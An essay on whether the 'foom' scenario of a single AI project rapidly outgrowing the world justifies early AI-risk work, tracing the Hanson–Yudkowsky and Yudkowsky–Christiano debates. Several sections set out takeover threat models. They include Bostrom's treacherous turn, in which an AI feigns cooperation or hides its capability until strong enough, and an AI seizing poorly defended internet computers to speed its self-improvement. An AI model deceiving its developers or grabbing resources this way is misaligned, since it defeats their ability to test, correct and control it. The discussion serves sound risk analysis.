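# Is a local intelligence explosion the only strong reason to work on AI risk now?

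## The claim and the terms it uses

Work on AI risk is research and policy that aims to keep future artificial intelligence from doing lasting harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. People who take that danger seriously still disagree about whether society should put much effort into the problem before the dangerous systems exist. On 3 August 2017 the American economist Robin Hanson published a blog post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, in which he wrote that, as far as he could tell, a scenario nicknamed "foom" was "still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now". In that scenario, one small AI project improves its own system so fast that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Hanson thinks this very unlikely and concludes that early work on AI risk may be worth much less than its supporters believe.

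The title sounds like an appeal for funding, but the argument is nearly the opposite. Hanson words it carefully, writing that a low estimate of the probability of foom "can imply a much lower social value ...". He doesn't claim that a low estimate must imply this, or that the work would have no value.

Hanson's claim also doesn't cover the developers' own precautions. A firm that loses control of its AI loses its investment and may face lawsuits and retaliation, so it has its own reasons to be careful, and Hanson wants it to be. He doubts that everyone else needs to work on the problem, least of all "many decades or centuries before such innovations may appear". He allows one motive besides foom, the ambition to keep all future generations, biological or artificial, under the tight control of the present one. He doesn't share that ambition, and the problem seems to him very hard and "not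 obviously worth solving".

Hanson limited the claim further in the comments on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019), a direct reply by Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy. Hanson agreed that a few people should work now on any problem that will matter eventually, so that somebody is keeping watch and can warn the rest. He objected that people were asking for far more than this "minimal tracking effort". The dispute is therefore over work on a much larger scale than a handful of researchers with a small budget.

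The day after publishing the 2017 post, Hanson polled his Twitter followers: if AI risk is a priority now, why? The options were foom, "value drift" (a default future with bad values) and "collapse" (a failure of property rights). He added the poll to the post without vote counts. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he described foom as the fear "most worrying my Twitter followers lately". Hanson has argued about foom since 2008, so his followers are unlikely to be representative of other people, and the popularity of a fear is little evidence for the argument behind it. Hanson would agree with the second point, since when Dai took "main reason" as a remark about people's motives, Hanson answered that he had meant the best arguments. Dai reasonably replied that a poll about motives in the same post had made this hard to see.

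Hanson's disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, his main opponent on foom, is older than the post. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and before that spent nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and did much to make the control of superhuman AI a subject of study. They once shared a blog, where they debated how likely foom was in 2008. The debate later became a book. In *A.I. Old-Timers*, a post from May of that year, Hanson already held most of his later position. He thought it "on its face rather unlikely" that a program would rewrite itself so fast that within months humanity's fate would depend on its friendliness. He said someone should think about it, and that it might as well be Yudkowsky, but that too many people were treating it as the default future. He made almost the same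 complaint fourteen years later in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022).

### The local explosion

"Local intelligence explosion" is the formal name for foom, which Hanson's 2017 post describes step by step. A small team runs an AI system, and both are tiny by world standards. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, meaning a single discrete change with large consequences, and the system gets much better. It can then help the team quickly find several related innovations, which improve it again. (Hanson allows a variant that needs no clever idea, in which the system grows past some natural threshold and its abilities jump out of proportion to its size.) Meanwhile, everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less. By the end, this one system is better than the rest of the world combined at some key task. The task might be theft, meaning taking other people's resources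 while guarding its own, or innovation, meaning making itself better at a wide range of mental work. Its resources then grow until it has in effect taken over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the scenario at length, calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

A local explosion is a demanding scenario because it requires one project to outpace the rest of the world. Hanson says outright that some weaker beliefs do not amount to it. You can believe that machines will become far smarter than people, that this will happen soon, and that a world full of smart machines will innovate much faster than ours, and still expect no local explosion, because many competing projects could advance together. That would be an industry-wide intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research across many developers at once and progress accelerates sharply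 without any one project leaving the others behind.

### Fast, discontinuous, local, soon

People who argue about foom tend to run four properties together, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from sliding between them.

Progress is fast when capability rises a lot in a short time. Bostrom calls a "takeoff", the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it, fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A takeoff of any speed could have one project in front or fifty. Hanson expects very fast growth without foom. In a 2023 restatement that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* discusses, he suggests that the world economy might come to double every few months, after a transition some time in the next few centuries. In 2014 he estimated that it was doubling every fifteen years. An acceleration on that scale would be hard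 to live through, but it would be neither local nor soon. It also need not come in jumps. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson observes that change in periods such as the industrial revolution and the computer age was fast but not "lumpy".

Progress is lumpy when it comes in a few large jumps, and each such jump is a discontinuity. Suppose AI research advances slowly until 2150, when someone publishes an insight that raises every laboratory's systems by one level, and then advances slowly again. That jump is a discontinuity, even though progress over the century as a whole is slow, every laboratory shares the gain, and the jump is far in the future.

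Progress could be local without being fast or soon. For example, a firm in the twenty-second century could guard its methods well and add a little to its lead each year until nobody could challenge it.

"Soon" refers only to calendar time. Dozens of firms at about the same level might improve their systems at a steady, unremarkable pace and still have them doing most office work by 2032, because the systems were already close to being able to do it.

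Dai pressed Hanson on this last property in the thread under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. He could not see why Hanson, who had spent years debating foom, found "no foom, but AGI may be close" too far-fetched even to mention. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. As an example of the view, Dai quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks the work is urgent even though he does not think foom is highly likely. Christiano had estimated a chance of about 15% that human labour would be obsolete within ten years, and about 35% within twenty, while stressing how unsure he was. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them. He argued that machines have displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for a century, that at this rate AGI is a long way off, and that reaching it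 so soon would take "a huge unprecedented foom-like lump of innovation".

So in Hanson's forecast, early AGI and a discontinuous jump go together because he trusts the automation trend, not because one logically requires the other. Someone who thinks past job displacement is a poor guide to AI, perhaps because systems can improve for years before they replace many workers, can expect AGI early without expecting a large jump. This is a disagreement about forecasting, and people on either side of it can agree with Hanson that foom is unrealistic.

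### Alignment, and two shapes of argument

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, which matters more the more capable it is. Most of the early work that Hanson and Dai argue about is alignment research, though an AI that obeys its users perfectly could also do great harm, for instance in a war.

The other pair of terms, conjunctive and disjunctive, describes how an argument's conditions combine. A conjunctive argument requires all of several conditions to hold, so its conclusion can be no more probable than the least probable condition. A disjunctive argument requires only one of them, so its conclusion is at least as probable as the most probable condition. With three independent conditions at 50% each, the chance that all three hold is 12.5% and the chance that at least one holds is 87.5%.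 The choice of structure can therefore greatly affect an estimate before anyone has looked at evidence. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each. Joseph Carlsmith models catastrophe from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all come true, and Nate Soares models it as a set of conditions any one of which would be enough. The entry adds that both models are simplifications, since in reality the two structures mix.

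In his Quillette essay *What are reasonable AI fears?*, as quoted in a forum thread, Hanson puts the probability of foom at "much less than one percent" because it requires so many unlikely assumptions to all hold. The AI must find a far faster way to improve itself, the method must work across a very wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude, the AI must turn into an agent with goals of its own, those goals must change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice.

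Hanson's 2023 estimate of "much less than one percent" applies only to the longer list. In 2017, he defined foom as a small project outgrowing the world, without requiring a change of goals. Since adding conditions can't make a list more probable, the shorter list must be at least as probable as the longer one. It may be much more probable if you think, as many alignment researchers do, that some of the added items are not so unlikely. Hanson would presumably still call the shorter list improbable.

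Dai's reply is disjunctive, as its title indicates. He lists four further reasons for urgency and needs only one of them to succeed. The weakness of any such list is that a reason to think AI is dangerous is not by itself a reason to act early. Suppose there were ten routes to catastrophe, meaning ten separate chains of events by which AI could do lasting harm on a civilisational scale. AI would then be very dangerous, but nobody would have a reason to start work this year if people could deal with all ten just as well in twenty years.

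### Three tests for a reason to act early

Hanson's posts and interviews, mostly from 2017 to 2022, suggest three tests for whether a route justifies early effort by society at large. He never lists them himself, so the division into three is an interpretation.

The harm has to be great. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* Hanson imagines a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars to where the passengers are. The firm notices quickly and replaces the AI. This is a nuisance, and no one needs to prepare for it decades ahead.

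The damage also has to fall on people other than those who control the AI. Economists call this an externality. Without one, the people in control already have every reason to prevent the damage. Hanson compares AI systems to organisations: people each try to keep their own firm under control, and he is "not especially threatened by your losing control of yours". He grants that cars, planes and nuclear power plants are different because they can hurt bystanders, and for such cases he would rely on liability and insurance.

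Another test is early leverage, the extent to which effort spent now achieves more than the same resources saved and spent later. Hanson's default is to wait. He told the research group AI Impacts in September 2019 (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*) that we will know more about the problem later and that spending now has an opportunity cost, so there has to be a compelling reason to spend now. A problem can pass the other two tests and fail this one badly, as nuclear weapons would have in the year 1500. The harm is vast and most of it falls on outsiders, but nobody alive then could have done anything useful about it. Hanson uses the same year to make the same point about twentieth-century weapons and organisations.

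The argument therefore has the mixed structure that the forum entry describes. One route is enough to refute Hanson, but that route has to pass all three tests. He thinks foom would come closest to passing them if it were likely. He is puzzled that so many AI risk experts reject Yudkowsky's scenario but still work on AI risk. If AI progress is not unusually lumpy, he asked them in 2022, "why are early efforts at AI control design especially valuable?"

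In Hanson's post, "now" meant August 2017, when he could write of innovations that were perhaps decades or centuries away. For a reader today it means late 2026, and many people expect a much shorter wait. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and guesses that it has a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In *The basic argument for AI safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that even a 1% chance that within a decade we develop technology we can't be confident of surviving is enough to warrant urgent investigation and precautions. One commenter objected that today's language models lack abilities AGI would need, and that there is little to no evidence of AGI in the near future. That may be right, but a sceptic would have to be very confident to put the chance below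 1%.

These estimates matter for early leverage, because the case for saving resources until later weakens as "later" gets closer. They don't make foom any likelier. Hanson could therefore have been right in 2017 and be wrong in 2026, even if he has no reason to change his views on local explosions.

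## Why a local intelligence explosion would call for work in advance

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely a local explosion is, but they mostly agree that if one were coming, it would call for early work. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that Yudkowsky's case for such work was "a perfectly plausible argument given that scenario". If the explosion is over before anyone can respond, people can influence it only beforehand. And if nobody can predict when it will happen, they can't wait until just before it to start work.

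### From one small team to the whole world

In Hanson's outline, a small team finds a large innovation, the improved system helps find more, and the project ends up better than everyone else combined at innovation or theft. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the 2008 blog posts and 2011 live debate in which Yudkowsky gave his reasons for expecting this.

Yudkowsky thought that a mind gets its power mostly from its architecture, the basic design that lets it learn, and that a good architecture depends on a modest number of deep insights. In 2011 he guessed that the field still needed about ten, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. If so few are missing, a small team could plausibly find the last of them on its own.

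The system then starts to improve itself. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If an outside force improves a system at a constant rate *m*, its ability after time *t* is *y = mt*, a straight line. If the system improves itself at a rate proportional to its ability, then *dy/dt = my*, and its ability grows exponentially, as *y = e^(mt)*. Yudkowsky expected a real system's improvements either to run out quickly or to become too fast for people to follow, not to trace this curve neatly. He argued that a pace people could follow would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right shape. One reader correctly objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't determine whether growth is slow or fast. But Yudkowsky put little weight on the equation, and wrote in the same post that he didn't believe any mathematics could predict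 the course of a takeoff quantitatively.

He also described ways in which a slow process could suddenly speed up. Suppose an AI calculates that it needs fifty years to make its planned changes to itself. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and has 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the changes take five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement also runs on the extra machines. Yudkowsky expected the sharpest acceleration once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject.

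Hanson summed up the scenario as growth by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, or some sixty doublings at roughly one every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement until it had nanotechnology, and more growth after that. Elsewhere in the debate, he said that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument.

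Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. How fast an explosion must be to prevent a response therefore depends on how soon other people notice it and what they can do about it. A project that takes two years may leave the world no better prepared than one that takes a week if it stays secret, but if it is visible, rival governments have time to sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres.

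### No second attempt and no one to step in

People usually make complicated technology safe by letting it fail and then correcting it. Hanson's taxi firm can replace its faulty scheduling AI because the firm is still in charge. After a local intelligence explosion, nobody would be able to replace a faulty AI.

Yudkowsky gave a further reason why the first attempt would be final. In what he called the default case, researchers with only a shallow understanding build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it does so. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its values, which are then fixed for good, whatever they happen to be. To avoid this, the developers would need a guarantee before the process began that would hold through a billion successive modifications. So the safety work would have to be finished by the start of the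 explosion.

Hanson relies on law, competition, social norms and politics to keep organisations under control. These outside checks work because any single offender is weaker than everyone else acting together, so they would also fail against an AI stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hanson accepted in his 2017 post that safety could then depend more on starting from a safe design.

It is less clear whether the world would get a warning. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that if the real acceleration begins only when an AI can rewrite a textbook, people might see AI approaching that level years or decades ahead. Yudkowsky said the AI might instead reach that level during a cascade that began with something more primitive. Another reader thought an AI could stay hidden even through a six-month takeoff.

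### The treacherous turn

A project's own developers might get no warning either, even if they tested their system carefully. Bostrom describes how this could happen in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that also circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which AI gradually spreads through transport, industry and the military. A driverless truck crashes and a drone fires on civilians, but better systems have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a system that approaches general intelligence, tests it in a closed environment and finds that it is cooperative, and more so as it becomes more capable. When they release it, it causes a catastrophe.

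Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for a scenario in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and reshapes the world to suit its own goals. In the simplest version, the AI deliberately deceives its developers by cooperating, because they would otherwise shut it down or change it. Bostrom also describes a stranger version, in which the AI doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might then malfunction in a way that teaches them a false lesson and makes them trust the next system more.

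In a third version, the AI isn't deceptive at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and while its abilities are limited, it can only do this by being helpful and pleasant and by making money. Later it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, in the sense that being helpful was then the best way to achieve its goal, but it was a poor guide to what the AI would do with more options.

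Testing can only partly reassure developers if a dangerous system might pass every test. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that their system is safe, a 20% chance that it is dangerous in ways that tests will reveal, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous but will pass every test. If it passes, they can rule out the second possibility, and their confidence that it is safe should rise to 75%. More tests of the same kind would not raise it further. For that they would need other evidence, such as a proof about the system's design or a way to inspect its reasoning. Neither is easy to produce in the weeks before a release, which is a reason to start developing such methods early.

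### Half a percent a year

Hanson put numbers on the part of the argument about the unknown date. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he supposed that AI arrives in a single jump after an average wait of two centuries. If the jump is equally likely in every year, the chance of it coming next year is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. "Half-a-percent is pretty high," he conceded, "I guess we better do something". Over ten years the chance is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%.

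If the average is still 200 years but progress comes in many small steps, Hanson says AI will take about that long, give or take 10%. It would then arrive roughly 180 to 220 years from now, and the chance of seeing it in the next decade would be close to zero.

The probability that AI arrives within ten years falls quickly as the number of jumps it needs goes up. If it needs two successive jumps, each with an average wait of 100 years, the chance that both happen within ten years is about 0.5%, a tenth of the figure for a single jump. With three jumps and the same total average wait of 200 years, it is about 0.05%. With a hundred, the standard deviation of the arrival date is 20 years, which matches Hanson's 10%. Using the 5% figure therefore requires believing in something close to a single decisive jump. Hanson thought even the single-jump figure was too high, because we can tell roughly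 that we aren't almost there.

This calculation also applies if the jump is not local. If every laboratory shared the insight behind the jump, the world would be just as unprepared, although rivals could still check one another.

The contrast between a single jump and smooth progress is also much weaker when the average wait is short. If the average wait is 20 years, a single jump has about a 40% chance of happening within ten. Smooth progress would still put AI about 20 years away, but anyone who thought the safety work would take 15 years would have to start soon in either case.

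### What *Superintelligence* needs the jump for

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) describes the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as combining a focus on alignment, the assumption that superintelligent AI will probably arrive through a sudden jump in capability, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. He holds that the assumption of a jump is crucial to Bostrom's claims that one AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that developers can't solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely.

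He seems right that if capability rises gradually, developers can learn by trial and error, because they will see many weaker systems go wrong while they can still do something about it.

The claim about decisive strategic advantage is more doubtful. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that one project or nation could win such an advantage even if progress were gradual. He admits that this didn't happen in the industrial revolution, when a few leading nations gained enormous power but kept one another in check. A gradual lead also wouldn't take others by surprise, since they would have time to see it growing. Kokotajlo's argument may therefore support Bostrom's conclusion about domination but not the case for starting early.

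Gradual progress would give developers some warning of treacherous turns. Some early systems would probably attempt deception clumsily and get caught, which would alert developers to deliberate deception. There would be less warning about an AI that keeps its sponsor happy and has nothing to hide until it discovers a better plan, though a slightly weaker system might discover a cruder plan and fail. A jump in capability makes both kinds of treacherous turn much more dangerous because it skips the weaker systems that would have failed publicly.

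Adamczewski also found that the arguments had changed since Bostrom's book. Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI risk researcher, dropped the assumption of a discontinuity but kept the focus on alignment. They argued that misaligned AI could gradually push human values aside. Other writers pointed to risks that have little to do with alignment, such as misuse and war. Adamczewski thought the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and he asked people who prioritize AI risk to say which argument had actually persuaded them.

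His complaint about detail is less fair now than it was in 2019. Carlsmith's six-condition model of power-seeking AI, for example, is a more careful later argument, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat the problem of power-seeking as an influential argument in its own right. The role of self-improvement has also changed in some statements of the danger. *The Problem* bases much of its case on the speed and memory of digital minds, which should let smarter-than-human AI drastically outperform people, and adds that self-improvement *can* create a feedback loop. AI's advantage over humans could be dangerous without a local explosion, even if no single AI had an advantage over all the others.

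### How many things have to be true

The case for urgency is only as good as the scenario behind it, and the scenario has many parts. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks a rapid AI catastrophe into a chain of six conditions. Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, counts anything from minutes to a couple of weeks as fast. In simplified form, his chain is:

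1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs for a catastrophe or lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it fast.
4. It turns that knowledge into control of something dangerous, also fast.
5. The knowledge and control together are enough to cause a catastrophe.
6. It misuses them fast.

Luuk thinks the third condition usually fails when the AI needs new knowledge about the physical world, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but didn't detect it until 2012. In Luuk's simulation, even an agent that always picked the most promising hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish its search in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one. The simulation is little more than an illustration, because he set each physical test to take 100 times as long as a digital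 one. He also assumed that intelligence helps an agent choose which test to run but never helps it design a quicker one.

Luuk accepts that purely digital settings are an exception, because trial and error there can run at the speed of computers. This is a large exception for a theory of self-improving software. An AI could do much of the work of improving itself without a laboratory, though training a large model still takes time. It might meet Luuk's bottleneck only when it needed new physical technology to overpower everyone else, and it might not need any, because stealing money or computing power is also digital.

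Luuk presents his conditions as sufficient for a fast catastrophe, so a catastrophe could still happen if one of them fails. The conditions also start from a superintelligent AI that already exists, and they don't mention rivals. Hanson's doubts are mostly about the stage before that. In a 2023 post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* discusses, he notes that the leading venture would also have to keep others from using its key innovation, and that its system would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems as it grew.

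In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson asked why the owners would fail to notice. He argued that the AI becomes superintelligent only at the end of the explosion, so its superintelligence can't explain why nobody stopped it near the beginning. A reader answered that developers had no good way to measure which qualities of a model were dangerous, and nothing that would halt a training run when a measurement got too high. Hanson replied that firms track their revenue in great detail and would soon investigate if customers began to leave. But a system capable of what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would keep its customers happy until it no longer needed them. This is probably the best use of Bostrom's idea for someone who believes in foom, because it explains how an early failure could go unnoticed without assuming that the AI is already all-powerful. It does assume that the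 AI learns to hide its aims before anyone catches it trying to.

### Would early work fit the AI that arrives?

Even if a local intelligence explosion were certain, it would justify early work only if that work were useful. Hanson told AI Impacts that people who anticipate problems usefully tend to have a concrete design to work from, and that abstract descriptions of a future system are a poor substitute. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, suggested that the problems researchers study now might share parts with later ones, and that a field takes time to build. Hanson answered that you want to build a field just before you need it.

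If a local explosion could come in any year, nobody can know when "just before" is, which makes that answer much weaker. His point about designs still applies. The surprise that makes early work urgent also makes it harder to do well, because nobody can study in advance an innovation that only the small team behind it foresaw.

The 2008 discussion is a small test of how well such work lasts. Yudkowsky pictured an AI that rewrote its own code, and wanted guarantees that its values would survive each rewrite. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that a working AI's code would probably be short and already well optimised, and that the mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients, which even the AI might find hard to understand. Today's large language models look much more like the commenter's description, and a method for checking rewritten code would do little to explain a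 trained network. Bostrom's warning about testing has lasted better because it applies to any system that behaves differently when it has more power, whatever its design.

Work done now is also more likely to be relevant if the explosion comes soon. An AI that took off in 2028 would probably resemble the systems researchers can study in 2026, while one that took off in 2150 might have almost nothing in common with them. The 5% in Hanson's example covers only the next ten years, but current work is most likely to be relevant to an explosion in that period, which would also leave little time to do the work later.

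## Whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world

One project can outgrow everyone else only if it finds an improvement large enough to matter globally and keeps its rivals from using it while it grows. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about the typical size of improvements. Competition between AI companies has since provided some evidence about how long a lead can last.

### How large innovations usually are

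In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson offered academic citations as the most concrete measure of how lumpy progress is. Most papers get few citations, and the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. If a few giant insights drove a field, a few papers should collect most of its citations. Hanson added that the distribution of citations looks much the same in every field and period.

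If citations follow the same pattern everywhere, that is a problem for Hanson's argument, because the pattern may reflect how academics cite each other rather than how large their discoveries are. He partly conceded this, saying that lumpiness may still vary by field "in some more fundamental sense". Citations also don't measure how much an idea improved a machine's performance.

Hanson's example of locomotives is better in this respect. He recalled a record, going back to about 1800, of the best locomotive at each date. In both speed and energy efficiency, the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. His explanation is that a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works well. For instance, a more powerful engine is of limited use until someone improves the brakes and the track.

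In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson accepts that progress in narrow fields can jump, but argues that these jumps average out over a field as wide as "mental tasks". Suppose there are a hundred equally important kinds of mental work, and someone doubles AI's performance at one of them. The average over all hundred rises by only 1%. If such jumps come at unrelated times, the average climbs fairly smoothly. A local intelligence explosion needs a jump in the average itself, which Hanson thinks would be a bigger breakthrough than a revolution in energy or transport.

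This calculation fails if one technique improves all hundred kinds of work at once. Hanson doubts that such techniques are common, because most of the value of our tools comes from specialised ones, and he expects intelligence to consist of many tools, none of them fully general. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly objected that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He says his case for worry does not depend on any subtler idea of intelligence.

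Alexander seems right that language models count against Hanson on this point. The same kind of training made them better at translation, programming and writing essays, without a separate breakthrough for each. But a general ability can improve in small steps, and this one has improved over many models from several companies.

### Apes, chips and Go

Yudkowsky's best-known counterexample is the human brain. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase made chimpanzees somewhat cleverer monkeys, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Similarly, AI developers might make their models a hundred times larger every few years and get modest gains each time, until one increase produced a system that could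 conquer the world.

Hanson, by contrast, told AI Impacts that, according to the research on human uniqueness, language and cultural evolution came from several modest changes to the brain rather than a clearly different architecture. On his account, humans pulled ahead because they could copy and accumulate one another's discoveries. If so, a whole population that shared its ideas outgrew the other apes over a very long time. That is still alarming for anyone in the apes' position, but it is a poor model for one secretive project.

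Yudkowsky also argues that past trends come from a world in which the innovators themselves hardly changed. His example is computer chips. Human engineers took about eighteen months to double the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers who thought a million times faster would do the same amount of thinking in about 47 seconds. Nobody could build a chip factory that quickly, so the actual doubling time would depend on other bottlenecks, but it would be strange to expect it to stay at eighteen months.

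Unlike locomotives, AI may well design better versions of itself, which is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation from earlier technologies. But a single project wouldn't necessarily get all the benefit. If five companies have AI systems that can do research, all five can speed up.

In 2017, the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. After days of training, it was stronger than the earlier DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, because a fairly simple, general method had so quickly overtaken centuries of accumulated human knowledge of the game.

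Hanson accepted in 2019 that AlphaGo was a lump, meaning that it stood out from what you'd expect if all research teams made equal and steady progress, but he thought it was no larger than other lumps in the previous seventy years of computing. He also argued that experienced AI researchers could list the simplifying assumptions that made the problem manageable. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result without human help, which it can't do when learning to run a company or fight a war.

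AlphaGo Zero is decent evidence that AI can go from weak to superhuman very quickly at tasks where a computer can score the results. AI research is partly like this, since a program can test whether new code runs faster. However, getting better at Go didn't make AlphaGo Zero better at anything else, so the jump was in the kind of narrow field where Hanson expects jumps.

### Ten large jumps in thirty-eight trends

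Both sides can easily choose examples, so a more systematic search is useful. Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress. They took a measure such as the speed of travel, extended its earlier trend, and calculated how many years of ordinary progress a new invention had delivered at once. They counted a jump as large if it equaled more than a century of progress at the old rate. Across 38 trends, they found ten events that produced large jumps and held up under scrutiny.

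Ten jumps is more than you would expect if most technologies improved as gradually as Hanson's locomotives. But the team had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and warned that their results don't give the rate for technology in general. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate that rate and got 24%. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, because people have worked on AI for more than sixty years and may already have found the easy breakthroughs. Foom also requires a jump around human-level ability, not just somewhere along the way.

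Many of the jumps were also less important than they sound. In the First World War, Germany built the Paris Gun, which could fire a shell 40 kilometres into the air, about six times as high as anything people had launched before. It frightened Parisians but achieved little militarily. Designers can often improve one feature enormously if they neglect the rest, and an AI that breaks a record on one test may be a similar case. AI Impacts examined AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program often cited as a sudden breakthrough, but did not include it in the list.

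Other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been improving gradually for years before one first flew across the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919. Even that plane was much faster than any ship, so the record time for the crossing fell suddenly. This pattern seems to me the most favourable to Yudkowsky, because an AI might get steadily better at research for years and have little effect until it could do the whole job without a person.

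Both sides find nuclear weapons the hardest example to dismiss. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, argued that anyone trying to predict the first atomic bomb should have studied the physics of chain reactions, not the typical impact of new inventions. Shah replied that physicists had a specific reason to expect a jump, because the bomb relied on entirely new physics, and that he saw nothing comparable ahead for AI.

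The atomic bomb was one of the largest jumps in the history of weapons, and only the United States had it from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. The United States still didn't take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had reasons not to use them. An AI project might have neither limitation, but the case shows that even a huge jump confined to one country doesn't automatically bring a decisive strategic advantage.

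### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

By 2021, Paul Christiano had replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress among people worried about AI. He and Yudkowsky argued at length late that year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano predicted world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

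Christiano's main reason is that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to make than the best version, and often nearly as useful. If many people want the technology, somebody will build the worse version first. So he expects companies to have an AI that can transform the economy in four years before there is one that can do it in a year. For the same reason, he expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it.

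Yudkowsky replied that progress can surprise people even if it is smooth on some measure they identify only afterwards. If the effective IQ of AI tripled every year, researchers would publish a paper in a minor journal when it went from 5 to 15, and society would change completely when it went from 66 to 200. He added that governments may delay useful applications such as self-driving cars, which would keep the economic growth Christiano expects from appearing before dangerous systems do, and that an AI preparing what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn might act less capable than it is, which would also keep its early gains out of the growth figures.

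These replies could all be correct if the underlying technology improves gradually. Yudkowsky's deeper claim was that it won't. He pointed out that the Wright brothers didn't take a plane that almost flew and make its wings four times as large. He expects somebody to discover how to make machines truly intelligent, as somebody discovered how to make them fly.

Much of the discussion was about chimpanzees. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution since the Cambrian period. If that history is compressed into the lifetime of AI research, which dates from the mid-1950s, seven million years becomes about one year. The comparison shows how abrupt the change from that ancestor to humans was by evolutionary standards, though nobody thinks the two histories progressed at matching rates.

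Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make tools, so the potential for large gains could build up unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees its sales explode when it finally hires salespeople. AI companies, by contrast, are looking hard for anything that makes their products more useful, so they should find easy improvements early and leave few large ones to be discovered later.

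Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He agreed that selecting for generality should change the shape of the curve, but saw no reason to be confident that a system with most of a general intelligence's abilities would arrive first and have a modest effect. They disagree about whether the last missing piece of general intelligence is worth much more than all the earlier pieces. If an AI with 90% of the pieces can do about 90% of the useful work, Christiano is right. If it can do only 10%, adding the missing pieces will look like an explosion.

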